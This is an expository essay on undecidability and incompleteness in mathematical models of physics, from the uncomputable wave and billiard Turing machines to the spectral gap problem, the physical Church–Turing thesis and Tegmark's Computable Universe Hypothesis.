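Barrow asks what an incomplete theory would look like in practice. Some early unified theories of particle physics required all neutrinos to have zero mass. Experiments later showed that neutrinos do have mass, and physicists could respond by modifying the theories. Barrow says this looks more like inadequacy than Gödel's kind of incompleteness. He is right, because the original theories implied something false, whereas a system is incomplete in Gödel's sense when it can neither prove nor disprove some statement.

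Part of the dispute is over the word "law". After discovering Conway's rule, McCarthy's physicists would keep needing new axioms to prove that various patterns never die out. Gödel called statements of this kind general laws, and in his sense no finite list of laws is enough. But adding "this pattern never dies out" to the axioms does not change what any cell does, because the rule and the starting pattern already determine that the pattern survives. If a law is something that helps determine what happens next, Life needs only one law.

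*Unpredictability, undecidability, and uncomputability* (2020), a blog post by a physicist, calls incompleteness irrelevant to scientific practice because we can always add an axiom that settles the open statement. But we have to add the right axiom, because a false one, such as "this pattern eventually dies out", may cause no contradiction, and no finite run could refute it.

Dyson was therefore right that no finite, consistent theory with enough arithmetic will let us derive every general consequence of the laws, but it does not follow that the list of laws is endless. It may be endless for some other reason. Barrow mentions a possible bottomless tower of laws, of which only the top few noticeably affect our experience. Gödel's theorem is not evidence for such a tower, and if no algorithm could list its laws, the theorem would not apply to them as a whole.

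## Undecidable questions in models of physics since 1981

Since 1981 mathematicians and physicists have proved that many models of physics have limits of the kind Barrow expected, on what we can work out about the outcomes of known laws. The models range from a single bouncing particle to infinite sheets of quantum spins. Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2024), in *Undecidability in Physics*, survey these results. (They trace the first rigorous one to Arthur Komar, who showed in 1964 that no algorithm can always tell whether two states of a quantum field are macroscopically distinguishable.)

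Most of the proofs build a universal computer into the model and tie a physical property, such as whether a particle ever enters a certain region, to whether the computer halts. An algorithm that could always determine the property would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Independence also follows, as it did in Life. If the computer searches for a contradiction in ZFC, then ZFC cannot settle whether that particular system has the property, provided ZFC is sound.

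In nearly all of these models, a computer can follow what the system does from moment to moment, at least for any finite stretch of time or any finite part of the system. The undecidable questions are about what the system eventually does, or about an infinitely large system. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out that an undecidable problem must involve an infinity somewhere, because a finite list of cases could be settled one by one.

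### A wave with an uncomputable height

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the wave equation, which describes sound and light, can turn a computable starting wave into an uncomputable one. They call a wave computable if a program can calculate its height at any given point to any number of decimal places. Of the results in this section, theirs is the earliest and the one that most suggests a process no computer could follow.

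A simplified version of their construction uses a wave in three-dimensional space that starts at rest with height *f*(*r*) at every point a distance *r* from the centre. If waves travel at speed 1, the height at the centre at time *t* is *f*(*t*) + *t* × *f*′(*t*), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The slope affects this height because ripples from a whole sphere arrive at the centre together.

Now number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If program *n* halts after *s* steps, add to *f* the ripple

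10^−(*n*+*s*) × sin(10^*s* × (*r* − 1)),

and if it never halts, add nothing. (A fixed smooth factor can remove the ripples near the centre without changing them near *r* = 1.) No ripple is higher than 10^−(*n*+*s*), so a program that halts very late contributes almost nothing to the height. To compute *f* to *k* decimal places, it is enough to run the first *k* programs for *k* steps each.

At *r* = 1, however, the ripple for program *n* has height 0 and slope 10^−*n*, no matter how late the program halts. So *f*(1) is 0, and *f*′(1) is a decimal whose *n*th place is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it does not. The height of the wave at the centre at time 1 equals *f*′(1), which no algorithm can compute.

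Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the result depends on how we measure closeness between waves. Pour-El and Richards counted two waves as close if their heights nearly agree everywhere. Such waves can still have very different slopes, and focusing turns differences in slope into differences in height. If we also require the slopes to nearly agree, the starting wave above no longer counts as computable, because no program can approximate its slope at *r* = 1. Weihrauch and Zhong proved that if a program can approximate both the heights and the slopes of a starting wave, a program can also approximate the later heights. Barrow likewise traces the uncomputability to starting data that are not very smooth.

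The uncomputable number is already present in the starting slopes, so the equation does not create it. Nobody could prepare this wave in a laboratory, because it has infinitely many, ever narrower ripples, and an error in the heights too small for any given instrument to detect could completely change the result at the centre.

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues warn more generally about results of this type. No program can always tell whether a number is exactly zero if the number is given only by ever better approximations. Any quantity that jumps from one value to another, even a simple step function, is therefore uncomputable if its inputs are given that way. Most later results avoid this difficulty by using only numbers with exact finite descriptions, such as fractions.

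### A moving particle that computes

In 1982 Ed Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer made of hard balls that collide without friction, much as gliders collide in Life. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle is enough. The particle moves through a three-dimensional box, bouncing off flat and parabolic mirrors, and its path reproduces the steps of a universal Turing machine. Almost every question about the particle's long-term behaviour is undecidable.

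Moore suspected that motion in fewer dimensions might be too simple for this. But Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that a particle on a flat table with fixed walls is enough. They store the machine's whole tape in the particle's position. Suppose each cell of the tape holds a 0 or a 1, and write *t*ₙ for the symbol in cell *n*, with negative numbers for the cells on the left. The tape then corresponds to the number

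*x* = 2 × (*t*₀/3 + *t*₋₁/9 + *t*₁/27 + *t*₋₂/81 + …).

If the only 1s are in cells 0 and 1, for example, *x* is 2/3 + 2/27 = 20/27. Only finitely many cells contain a 1, so *x* is always an exact fraction.

The particle's position must also record which cell the machine is reading. Miranda and Ramos reserve a small interval for each cell and put a shrunken copy of all the possible tapes inside it. Cell 0 gets the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, cell 1 the interval from 7/9 to 8/9, and cell −1 the interval from 1/9 to 2/9. The machine's head moves one cell to the right when the particle's position *y* changes to 3*y* if the head is at a negative cell, or to *y*/3 + 2/3 if it is at any other cell. Pairs of parabolic walls with a common focus produce these changes because they widen or narrow a parallel beam by a fixed factor.

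Reading a symbol is harder and requires a wall with many short sloping sections, which send the particle down one corridor if the cell contains a 0 and down another if it contains a 1. The sections become shorter and more numerous for cells further out, so a wall of finite length has infinitely many of them. Corridors also have to merge, which is possible only if the machine is reversible, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. This doesn't limit what can be computed, since Charles Bennett had shown that reversible machines can carry out any computation.

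The finished table is bounded and has only finitely many singular points on its edge. No algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the particle ever reaches the exit that stands for halting. No algorithm can always determine whether the path is periodic, either. The path is periodic exactly when the machine halts, because the particle then hits the last wall head-on, retraces its path to the starting wall, hits that head-on too, and repeats the trip forever.

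A computer can follow this particle because its position is an exact fraction each time the machine completes a step. The model is idealized in that it requires exact positions. If the line that encodes the positions were a metre long, the interval for cell 20 would be about 10^−10 metres wide, roughly the size of an atom, and every possible tape would have to fit inside it. A real ball and wall could not preserve the tape's contents beyond a short computation. The proof also requires unlimited time, since any question about the first million bounces has a computable answer.

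Moore's work also led to results about fluids. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and colleagues proved that Euler's equations for a fluid without viscosity allow a flow on a three-dimensional sphere for which no algorithm can always tell whether a speck carried from a given point ever enters a given region. They extended the result to ordinary three-dimensional space in 2023, with a flow whose total energy is infinite. Part of the motivation came from Terence Tao's proposal that a fluid might contain a machine that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which does the same, and so on, until the speeds become infinite after a finite time. In 2016 Tao showed that this can happen under a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity.

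### When the answer is already in the description

Miranda and Ramos consider a case in which we first find out, for every input, whether a machine halts, and then place the walls so that the particle goes left if it does and right if it does not. Predicting where the particle goes is then as hard as the halting problem, but the particle computes nothing. The infinite Life grid with a block of cells for every halting program has the same defect. To exclude such cases, Miranda and Ramos require the particle to reproduce the computation step by step, from a starting point that an algorithm can write down exactly.

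The results of Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria from 1991 do not meet this standard. Their subject was classical mechanics, in which a single formula for the energy, the Hamiltonian, determines how a system moves. They used the fact that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. For each equation they could write down an expression θ that equals 1 if there is a solution and 0 if there is none. They then combined the Hamiltonians of two known systems, one chaotic and one not:

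H = θ × H(chaotic) + (1 − θ) × H(regular).

No algorithm can decide which such formulas describe chaotic systems. For any consistent axioms of the usual kind, there is also a formula of this sort for which the axioms can neither prove nor refute that the system it describes is chaotic.

The value of θ depends on infinitely many candidate solutions. But the system has only two possible motions, both well understood, and an experimenter who watched it would soon know which it was. The difficulty is in decoding the formula. Nobody could build the system from the formula without first finding out whether θ is 0 or 1, so the experiment would reveal nothing new about the equation. Da Costa and Doria acknowledged that they had not dealt with particular systems of physical interest. Barrow adds that the undecidable questions about equilibrium from their work involve very large numbers of different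 forces and have not yet arisen in real problems.

### The spectral gap

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that the spectral gap problem, a question physicists regularly ask about materials, is undecidable. Cubitt called it the first undecidability result about a major problem that physicists would really try to solve. Zach (2015) repeated this claim with a question mark in *an undecidable quantum physics problem*.

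A quantum system that occupies a limited region can have only certain energies. The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy, which is that of the ground state, and the next one. If a material has a gap, a small enough disturbance cannot excite it, and distant parts of it are almost uncorrelated. When a material goes through a phase transition at very low temperature, the gap closes and distant parts become correlated. Physicists have argued for decades about whether particular models have gaps. One such model closely describes the mineral herbertsmithite, where a gap would be evidence for an unusual state of matter called a topological spin liquid.

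The theorem is about a square lattice of *L* × *L* sites. Each site holds a particle that has *d* basic states and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. The interactions are the same everywhere, so three small matrices (tables of numbers) specify the whole system: one for neighbours in a row, one for neighbours in a column and one for single sites. They determine the Hamiltonian *H_L*, a much larger matrix from which one can calculate the possible energies, λ₀, λ₁, λ₂, …, in increasing order. The gap at size *L* is λ₁ − λ₀.

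Cubitt and colleagues define "gapped" and "gapless" for the limit in which *L* grows for ever:

- The system is gapped if its ground state is unique and the gap stays above some fixed positive number for all sufficiently large *L*.
- The system is gapless if the energies just above the ground state fill in to form a continuous range as *L* grows.

Some systems are neither gapped nor gapless, but the theorem does not depend on them. Cubitt and colleagues constructed a system *H*(*n*) for each whole number *n*, all with the same *d* and each either gapped or gapless. If a certain universal Turing machine halts on input *n*, then *H*(*n*) has a gap of at least 1, in units of the strongest interaction; if the machine never halts, *H*(*n*) is gapless. Therefore, no algorithm can decide from the matrices whether a system has a gap.

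The matrix entries are all algebraic numbers, meaning that they solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, and an algorithm can compare such numbers exactly. *Logic Blog 2021* (2022) notes that the undecidability therefore does not come from the difficulty of telling whether a number is exactly zero.

### Building a computer into a ground state

Nothing changes in a ground state, but it can represent a computation if the steps are laid out in space. Mile Gu and colleagues had done this in 2009 for the simplest kind of magnet, in which every site points up or down. They arranged the energies so that successive rows of the ground state are successive generations of a cellular automaton.

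Cubitt and colleagues start from a tiling problem. A Wang tile is a square with a colour on each edge, and a set of tiles covers the plane if copies of them can fill it, without rotation, so that touching edges match. A tile set becomes a physical system if the states of each site stand for the tiles and every mismatch adds one unit of energy. The lowest energy is then zero exactly when the tiles can cover the lattice without a mismatch. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide which tile sets cover the whole plane, so it is undecidable whether the lowest energy stays at zero for every lattice size. Proving that the spectral gap is also undecidable takes more work.

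The proof uses Raphael Robinson's tiles from 1971, which can cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. Every such pattern contains squares with side lengths of every power of 4 (4, 16, 64 and so on), and the squares of each size are spread evenly over the plane.

A second layer of quantum states lies on top of the tiles. Along one edge of every square, the lowest-energy state is a superposition of all the stages of a computation, an idea that goes back to Richard Feynman:

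(|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |*T* − 1⟩|ψ_(*T*−1)⟩) / √*T*.

Here |*t*⟩ is the state of a clock at time *t*, and |ψ*ₜ*⟩ is the state of the machine at that time. The interactions between neighbours add energy to any state in which a stage does not follow from the one before it. Every square thus contains a record of the same computation, cut off when it runs out of room, and larger squares contain longer records.

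The machine also needs its input *n*, but the number of states per site must stay the same for every *n*. Cubitt and colleagues put the binary digits of *n* into one of the numbers in the interaction matrices. For *n* = 5, which is 101 in binary, they use the binary fraction 0.101. The recorded computation begins with a quantum algorithm that reads these digits exactly and writes them on the tape.

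They then add some energy to the state in which the machine has halted. In a single record this extra energy is tiny, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. With only one record as long as the lattice, the difference between halting and not halting would vanish in the limit. The tiles prevent this because, if the machine halts within the records of squares of some size, every such square contributes a little energy, and the number of these squares grows in proportion to the lattice's area. The total therefore grows without limit. If the machine never halts, the lowest energy stays slightly below zero, after a correction for squares too small to hold the input.

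Cubitt and colleagues proved that the system cannot avoid the extra energy by having a few mismatched tiles that spoil the records. A mismatch disturbs the pattern only nearby and adds more energy than it removes.

The last step makes this difference in energy determine whether there is a gap. It combines the system with a well-known gapless one and adds one state with energy 0. If the machine halts, all the other states have energies of at least 1, so the added state is the ground state and there is a gap. If it never halts, the continuous range of energies from the gapless system begins at or below 0, so there is no gap.

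### A gap that the axioms cannot settle

Cubitt and colleagues conclude that, for any consistent axioms that an algorithm can list, there are particular Hamiltonians for which the axioms can neither prove nor refute the existence of a gap. They wrote in 2015 that their methods could not pinpoint these Hamiltonians. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues explain how to specify one in principle, by letting *n* encode the search for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the resulting system is gapless, but ZFC cannot prove that it is.

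A gap corresponds to halting, so every gap in this family can be proved to exist, and the only unprovable truths are statements that a system is gapless. Nobody has shown that any of the famous gap problems is independent of ZFC.

### One dimension

Chains of particles are usually much easier to analyse than sheets, and tiles in a single row cannot force a pattern that never repeats. Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, nevertheless extended the theorem to chains. They replaced the tiling with marker states that divide the chain into segments, each containing a record of the computation. If a segment is just long enough for the machine to halt, its energy is slightly below zero, and the ground state of a long chain consists of as many such segments as possible. If the machine never halts, every segment adds energy. This is the reverse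 of the outcome in two dimensions.

| | Machine halts | Machine never halts | What larger and larger samples look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | gapped | gapless | gapless at first; a gap opens at some size if the machine halts |
| Chain | gapless | gapped | gapped at first; the gap closes at some size if the machine halts |

The chain's undecidability depends on a very delicate balance of energies. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, recall that the energy gained by a halting segment of *w* sites is at most 1 divided by 2^(2^*w*), which for ten sites is already less than 10^−308. They prove that adding any positive energy ε to every marker, however small, makes the problem decidable. Beyond a certain length, a halting segment gains less energy than was added to its marker, so checking chains up to that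 length is enough. An ε of 10^−20, relative to the other energies of the markers, rules out halting segments of seven or more sites.

Another change to the chain might leave the problem undecidable, and it is unclear whether undecidability on the square lattice is as easily disrupted. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think no comparably simple change would disrupt it, because Robinson's pattern is very rigid. They had shown in *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) that the lattice problem stays undecidable when the interactions are unchanged by a quarter turn, though each interaction then involves four particles.

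The proof for the chain also depends on how the gap is defined, because it uses the chain's ends. A 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues instead defines the gap for an infinite system without edges, and gives an algorithm for computing decreasing upper bounds that converge to its true value. If this "bulk" gap is smaller than a given number, the algorithm will eventually confirm it.

### Does a system settle down?

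Most large systems, left alone long enough, reach thermal equilibrium, in which quantities such as the average magnetization have steady values that depend on little more than the total energy. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved in 2021 that no algorithm can always determine whether a quantum system will reach thermal equilibrium. Their model is a chain in which only neighbours interact, and every pair of neighbours interacts in the same way.

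Here the computation takes place in time. Some of the particles carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine, and if the machine halts, a further process flips the remaining particles. The long-time average of a simple quantity, such as some property of each particle averaged over the chain, then depends on whether the machine halts, so no algorithm can compute it in every case. The proof needs both endless time and an infinitely long chain, since a finite chain has no room for an unlimited tape.

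*What the foundations of quantum computer science teach us about chemistry* (2021) contrasts this result with the great success of simplified models in chemistry. The two are compatible because the cases chemists care about may all be easy.

### Decidable and still unprovable

The gap problem is undecidable, and some statements about individual gaps are independent of ZFC. These are different properties, and Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, gives an example showing that one can hold without the other. A Hamiltonian is frustration-free if a single state gives every local interaction its lowest possible energy at once. A familiar case of frustration is three magnets on a triangle, where each pair has its lowest energy when its two magnets point in opposite directions, which all three pairs cannot do at once. Shiraishi asks whether a given set of interactions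 on a square lattice is frustration-free for all lattice sizes.

For any fixed number *d* of states per site, this problem is decidable. At each size, the condition amounts to a list of polynomial equations in the 2*d*⁴ numbers that specify the interactions. There are infinitely many equations across all sizes, but a theorem of Hilbert's implies that they all follow from finitely many of them. So there is some size *L*(*d*) such that every Hamiltonian with *d* states per site that is frustration-free at that size is frustration-free at all sizes.

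But Shiraishi constructs a particular frustration-free Hamiltonian for which ZFC cannot prove this, if ZFC is consistent. The construction uses Wang tiles that can cover the plane if and only if a search for a contradiction in ZFC never halts.

One finite calculation at size *L*(*d*) would be a proof in ZFC only if ZFC could prove that the number used for *L*(*d*) is suitable. Hilbert's theorem shows only that a suitable number exists. For the *d* in Shiraishi's example, ZFC proves that some number works as the test size but cannot prove this of any particular number. A correct decision program therefore exists, but ZFC cannot prove which program it is. No algorithm can compute a suitable *L*(*d*) for every *d*, because the values grow at least as fast as the busy beaver numbers.

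### What a laboratory could observe

Every laboratory sample is finite, and for a finite lattice we can compute the gap. With *d* states per site, the Hamiltonian of an *L* × *L* lattice is a matrix with *d* to the power *L*² rows, and standard algebra gives its energies to any precision. A 10 × 10 lattice with two states per site already gives a matrix with 2¹⁰⁰ rows. This makes the calculation extremely long, but like predicting a closed Life grid, it involves no independence from ZFC.

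Tachikawa's *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions the objection that this makes the spectral gap theorem meaningless. (The paper itself shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a certain kind of quantum field theory keeps its supersymmetry, a symmetry between two types of particle.) The objection is right about any one sample, but physicists study samples of several sizes and extrapolate to very large ones. The theorem shows that no rule for extrapolating can be right for every system. A lattice from the family could look gapless at every size anyone has tried, and then have a gap of 1 at the next size up. No algorithm can compute from the interactions how large the lattice must be before this happens.

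If somebody could build these lattices, an experimenter who found the gap of size 1 in a large enough sample would learn that the machine halts. An experimenter who found no gap would not know whether a larger sample has one. The experiment would not outdo an ordinary computer in either case, because a gap can appear only once the sample has room for a complete record of the halting run, and a computer could carry out the same run. A sudden change of behaviour at a certain size would still be interesting, and in 2018 Johannes Bausch and colleagues described such size-driven transitions as a new kind of quantum effect.

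Applying these results to real materials faces other obstacles even before size is considered. The models are highly artificial, and Cubitt and colleagues did not calculate *d*, which they expect to be extremely large. The problem may become decidable below some value of *d*, as it does for frustration-free chains of two-state particles. Real samples also have impurities and are never at absolute zero. According to Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, it is not known which of these properties remain undecidable at higher temperatures or with disorder. A related undecidable problem, the one behind *MIP\* = RE*, is estimating how well two players with entangled particles can do in a game. It becomes decidable if each entangled pair has a fixed amount of a certain kind of noise, although it remains extremely hard.

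Measurements also tend to be coarse. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of one-dimensional cellular automata into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks obey. For some automata with undecidable properties, they found a block rule with predictable behaviour. A physicist who could see only the blocks would have a reliable theory of them, even though no general method can answer certain questions about the individual cells.

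## Whether an algorithm could generate our universe

In most of the physical models with undecidable questions, a computer can still work out what happens next. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can also simulate every physical process in our universe. It is stronger than the original Church–Turing thesis, which is only that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically.

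If the physical thesis is true, our universe resembles the Game of Life, where incompleteness affects some statements about all of time but never statements about the next step. If the thesis is false, a given set of axioms may be unable to prove even what happens in the next step.

### Deriving the thesis from physical assumptions

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy stated four principles about machines and proved that any device satisfying them can calculate only computable results. He also claimed that every discrete, deterministic mechanical device satisfies the principles, which *Practical intractability* (2012) calls Thesis P. Such a device may change any number of its parts at once, whereas a Turing machine changes one small part at a time.

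Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate Gandy's argument with five assumptions about the physical world:

- The laws are the same everywhere.
- The laws are the same at all times.
- A region of finite size has only finitely many possible states.
- No information travels faster than some fixed speed.
- At the start, everything outside some finite region is in a blank state, and a blank region stays blank until something reaches it.

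To prove that such a world is computable, we divide space into equal cubes. Every cube has the same finite list of possible states. Over a short enough time, a cube's next state depends only on its own state and those of nearby cubes, so one finite table gives the next state in every case, and the world is in effect a three-dimensional cellular automaton. Only finitely many cubes are not blank at any time, and a computer can look up their next states one by one.

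Arrighi and Dowek show that the proof needs all five assumptions. Without a finite density of information, for example, a single cube could hold any whole number, and the law could apply an uncomputable function to that number in one step. Without a speed limit, a cell's next state could depend on the length of the whole row of marked cells beside it, so that the cell changes only if the program with that number halts. Without the blank surroundings, the starting state could already record which programs halt, as in the infinite Life grid with a block for every halting program.

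In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch instead proposed the thesis as a principle of physics in its own right. As *The Dirac Quantum Automaton* (2012) rephrases it, a quantum computer with finitely many parts must be able to simulate perfectly any physical process that we can describe in finite terms. Quantum computers are consistent with the thesis because, although they do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers, an ordinary computer can get the same results by multiplying matrices.

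Quantum theory alone does not imply the thesis, however. It requires only that a closed system evolve reversibly and that the probabilities add up to 1. In 1997 Michael Nielsen described an operation that meets this requirement and solves the halting problem. It takes a number *i* and a bit, leaves *i* unchanged, and flips the bit if and only if program *i* halts.

Arrighi and Dowek exclude such operations with quantum versions of Gandy's assumptions. Even a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has infinitely many possible states, so they instead require that a measurement on a finite region have finitely many possible outcomes. They also restrict the numbers that describe a quantum state to fractions and a limited set of related numbers, such as those built from fractions and √2. Otherwise, the digits of a single number could encode which programs halt. Under these restrictions,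 they prove that the world's evolution is computable.

It is unclear whether our universe meets the restrictions. Richard Feynman reportedly doubted that a finite volume could hold an infinite amount of information, but standard quantum mechanics gives even one particle on a line an infinite-dimensional set of states. Arrighi and Dowek themselves wonder whether we can divide space into cells without making some directions special.

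*The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) points out that Gandy's assumptions are simple universal statements, while the thesis is that for every physical system there *exists* a computable function that describes it. One signal faster than the speed limit would refute the assumption about speed, but no finite set of measurements could refute the thesis directly, because every finite list of results has a program that reproduces it.

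### A one-sentence law that no computer can run

A law can be perfectly explicit without being computable. Imagine a world that contains only a clock and a lamp, and number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The law of this world is:

*At time n, the lamp is on if program n eventually halts, and off if it never does.*

The law determines every event, and anyone who knows what a program is can understand the law. But no algorithm can generate the lamp's history, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The lamp world also breaks one of Gandy's assumptions. Either its law changes from one moment to the next or, if we count the clock's reading as part of the world's state, the clock needs infinitely many states.

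Incompleteness extends further here than in Life, to statements about a single moment. Suppose program *n* searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is sound, the lamp is off at time *n*, but ZFC cannot prove this, even if we add the law of the lamp to its axioms. An inhabitant could settle the question by looking at the lamp at time *n*. In Life, if the starting pattern is finite, a finite calculation settles any statement about one cell at one moment.

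The lamp is the kind of process Redden wanted evidence for, one whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable problem. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think our universe contains such a process, because the theorem also applies to descriptions of Life, which is computable.

### Where uncomputability could enter physics

If space is continuous, the exact distance between two particles can have infinitely many digits. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, meaning that no program can print their digits, because we can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many real numbers to list that way. No program could generate the exact history of a universe whose starting state included an uncomputable distance. The wave that Pour-El and Richards described also starts with uncomputable values, since its initial slopes already encode which programs halt.

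An approximation may be enough for physics, though. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, Geroch and Hartle (1986) consider a quantity *x* that changes with time according to d*x*/d*t* = 5(*x*² − *t*²) sin(*xt*). If *x* starts at a computable value, a computer can calculate its value at any later computable time as accurately as we like. A computer could not do this if a suitable uncomputable constant replaced the 5. Any string of 15 digits is computable, and according to *The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007), nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits. Tegmark adds that no experiment's outcome has depended on a true continuum.

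Hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can compute, would be a more dramatic failure of the thesis. A machine could do this if its first step took half a second, its second a quarter of a second, and so on, because it would finish infinitely many steps within one second. Aaronson argues in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that many hypercomputers seem possible only until one calculates their energy needs, because they would concentrate so much energy in a small region that they would collapse into black holes.

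General relativity might allow hypercomputation without speeding up the machine, because time can pass at different rates along different paths. Arrighi and Dowek mention work by Mark Hogarth and by Gábor Etesi and István Németi on spacetimes where this might be possible. In such a spacetime, a computer travels along a path on which time never ends. After a finite time, an observer on another path reaches a point from which the computer's entire journey lies in the past. If the computer is programmed to send a signal when a certain program halts, and no signal has arrived by then, the program never halts. Gandy's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes ordinary flat space and a common clock. But the computer would need unlimited memory and would have to run forever, and its signals would have to reach the observer intact.

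Geroch and Hartle were interested in whether a theory might predict an uncomputable number. Their example is

*K* = α₁/3 + α₂/9 + α₃/27 + …,

where α*ₙ* is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it does not. A computer can approach *K* from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding 1/3*ⁿ* whenever program *n* halts. It can never tell how close it is, since program 1 might still halt after 10¹⁷ steps and add a third. Even so, a theory that predicted *K* for some measurement would make a definite prediction, and physicists could test it. Each further digit would require them to find out whether more programs halt, and no routine method would always work.

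Quantum gravity, the unfinished theory meant to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, may contain such predictions. Some versions calculate averages by adding contributions from every possible four-dimensional shape of spacetime. To approximate the sum, a computer could build all the shapes that have *n* corners, discard duplicates and add up the contributions from the rest. But no algorithm can tell in every case whether two four-dimensional shapes are topologically the same, so this method fails.

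Another method might work. As a warning, Geroch and Hartle give the sum of 1/(3*ⁿ* × *L*(*n*)) over every program *n* that halts, where *L*(*n*) is the number of steps the program takes. This sum looks as uncomputable as *K*, but a program that halts very late contributes almost nothing, so running the first few programs for a limited time gives a good approximation. Physicists might also decide to count the duplicate shapes. *Noncomputability Arising In Dynamical Triangulation Model Of Four-Dimensional Quantum Gravity* describes a possible source of uncomputability that does not depend on comparing different topologies.

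Geroch and Hartle thought uncomputable predictions would be inconvenient but "far from a disaster for physics". In *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, Hartle adds that the theorem about duplicates applies to an algorithm for shapes of every size. If matching an experiment's accuracy requires only shapes with fewer than 100 building blocks, physicists can still compare the theory with observation.

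Aaronson finds the argument from quantum gravity unsatisfying because more recent work supports the opposite conclusion. Limits on how much information a region can hold suggest that about 10¹²² qubits describe the whole observable universe. An ordinary computer could then simulate it to high precision in about 2^(10¹²²) steps. Mateus Araújo, commenting on Aaronson's post, took the undecidable step as good evidence that physicists will eventually calculate the averages some other way.

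### Random outcomes

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's possible outcomes. If the outcomes are truly random, the law can be computable even though the history is not. Suppose the lamp's law is instead that it is on with probability ½ at each time, independently of every other time. A program can calculate the probability of any finite history, which is 1/2ⁿ for *n* moments. But the probability that some program prints the lamp's endless history is zero. Each program prints at most one endless sequence, each such sequence has probability zero, and adding these zeros for program 1, program 2 and so on still gives zero.

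This kind of uncomputability is useless for hypercomputation, because fair coin tosses carry no information about which programs halt. Uncomputable probabilities, however, could make hypercomputation possible. Arrighi and Dowek consider a quantum operation that involves an uncomputable number *u*. By repeating a measurement and counting the outcomes, an experimenter could estimate *u* more and more accurately, which no ordinary computer could do even with random coin tosses.

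*The Relativity of Existence* points out that if quantum outcomes are truly random, a complete description of reality needs a separate axiom for each one. This is a failure of determinism and does not depend on Gödel's theorem. A theory about a single coin toss is too simple to contain arithmetic, but it still leaves the result open if its only law gives the probabilities. For an endless series of tosses, adding one axiom per toss would settle every result, but with probability 1 no algorithm could list those axioms, so Gödel's theorem would not apply to the enlarged theory.

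Tegmark avoids fundamental randomness by supposing that every outcome happens on some branch of a larger reality. Seen from outside, the branching is deterministic, but an observer on one branch sees apparently random results. An algorithm could generate all the branches without picking one, and it might be much shorter than one that generates a single branch. A few lines of code can print every sequence of a thousand binary digits, while a program that prints just one typical sequence needs to be about as long as the sequence itself.

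### Short programs for the whole universe

If the universe has only finitely many states and lasts a finite time, it is trivially computable, because some program stores the whole history and prints it. The claim that a *short* program generates everything is much stronger.

Tegmark describes two proposals of this kind. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that every program that halts, and some that do not, corresponds to a physical reality. A single short program can run all the others by alternating among them and adding new ones as it goes, so nobody has to select the one for our universe. Schmidhuber also favoured giving shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra binary digit. On this view, we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with fairly simple laws.

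Wolfram is looking for a single rule that generates our universe, and writes in *What does your model say about the simulation argument?* (2020) that a definite computational rule determines everything that happens in it. He is reluctant to call this a simulation because the word suggests that something outside the universe chose the rule on purpose. He also maintains that all possible rules would appear to produce the same universe to suitable observers inside it. If so, there may be no single answer to which rule is ours.

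Tegmark finds it plausible that a short program could generate our universe, because brief physics papers can define both the known laws and some candidate starting states. This argument is only suggestive, since those papers use continuous quantities that no program can handle exactly.

### Tegmark's Computable Universe Hypothesis

Tegmark's proposal starts from the idea that the physical world is a mathematical structure, a collection of abstract entities with relations between them. Gödel's theorems made him worry that this idea might not make sense. The second theorem implies that we can never be completely certain that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and an inconsistent structure could not exist. The first theorem suggested to him that some relations might not be properly defined.

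The Computable Universe Hypothesis is meant to remove the worry. It holds that computations guaranteed to halt define all the relations in the structure that is our universe. "*n* is prime" is such a relation, because a program can always check it. For "there is a pair of primes larger than *n* that differ by 2", the obvious program searches for a pair and runs for ever if there isn't one. Tegmark distinguishes five positions on which structures physically exist:

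1. None do.
2. Only finite structures do.
3. Computable structures do as well.
4. So do structures whose defining computations may never halt.
5. So do still more general structures, including those with a continuum.

The hypothesis stops at the third position, and a more cautious version stops at the second. The hypothesis requires the structure to have a computable description but, unlike Schmidhuber's proposal, does not require a computation to produce the universe's history moment by moment.

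Tegmark admits that the hypothesis excludes almost every successful theory in the history of physics, since they all use real or complex numbers. One remedy is to use only algebraic numbers, which a computer can add, multiply and compare exactly. However, solving the differential equations of physics often leads to numbers and functions that are not algebraic. Tegmark also suggests that the continuum is an approximation to something discrete, just as the equations for a smooth fluid approximate the behaviour of many atoms.

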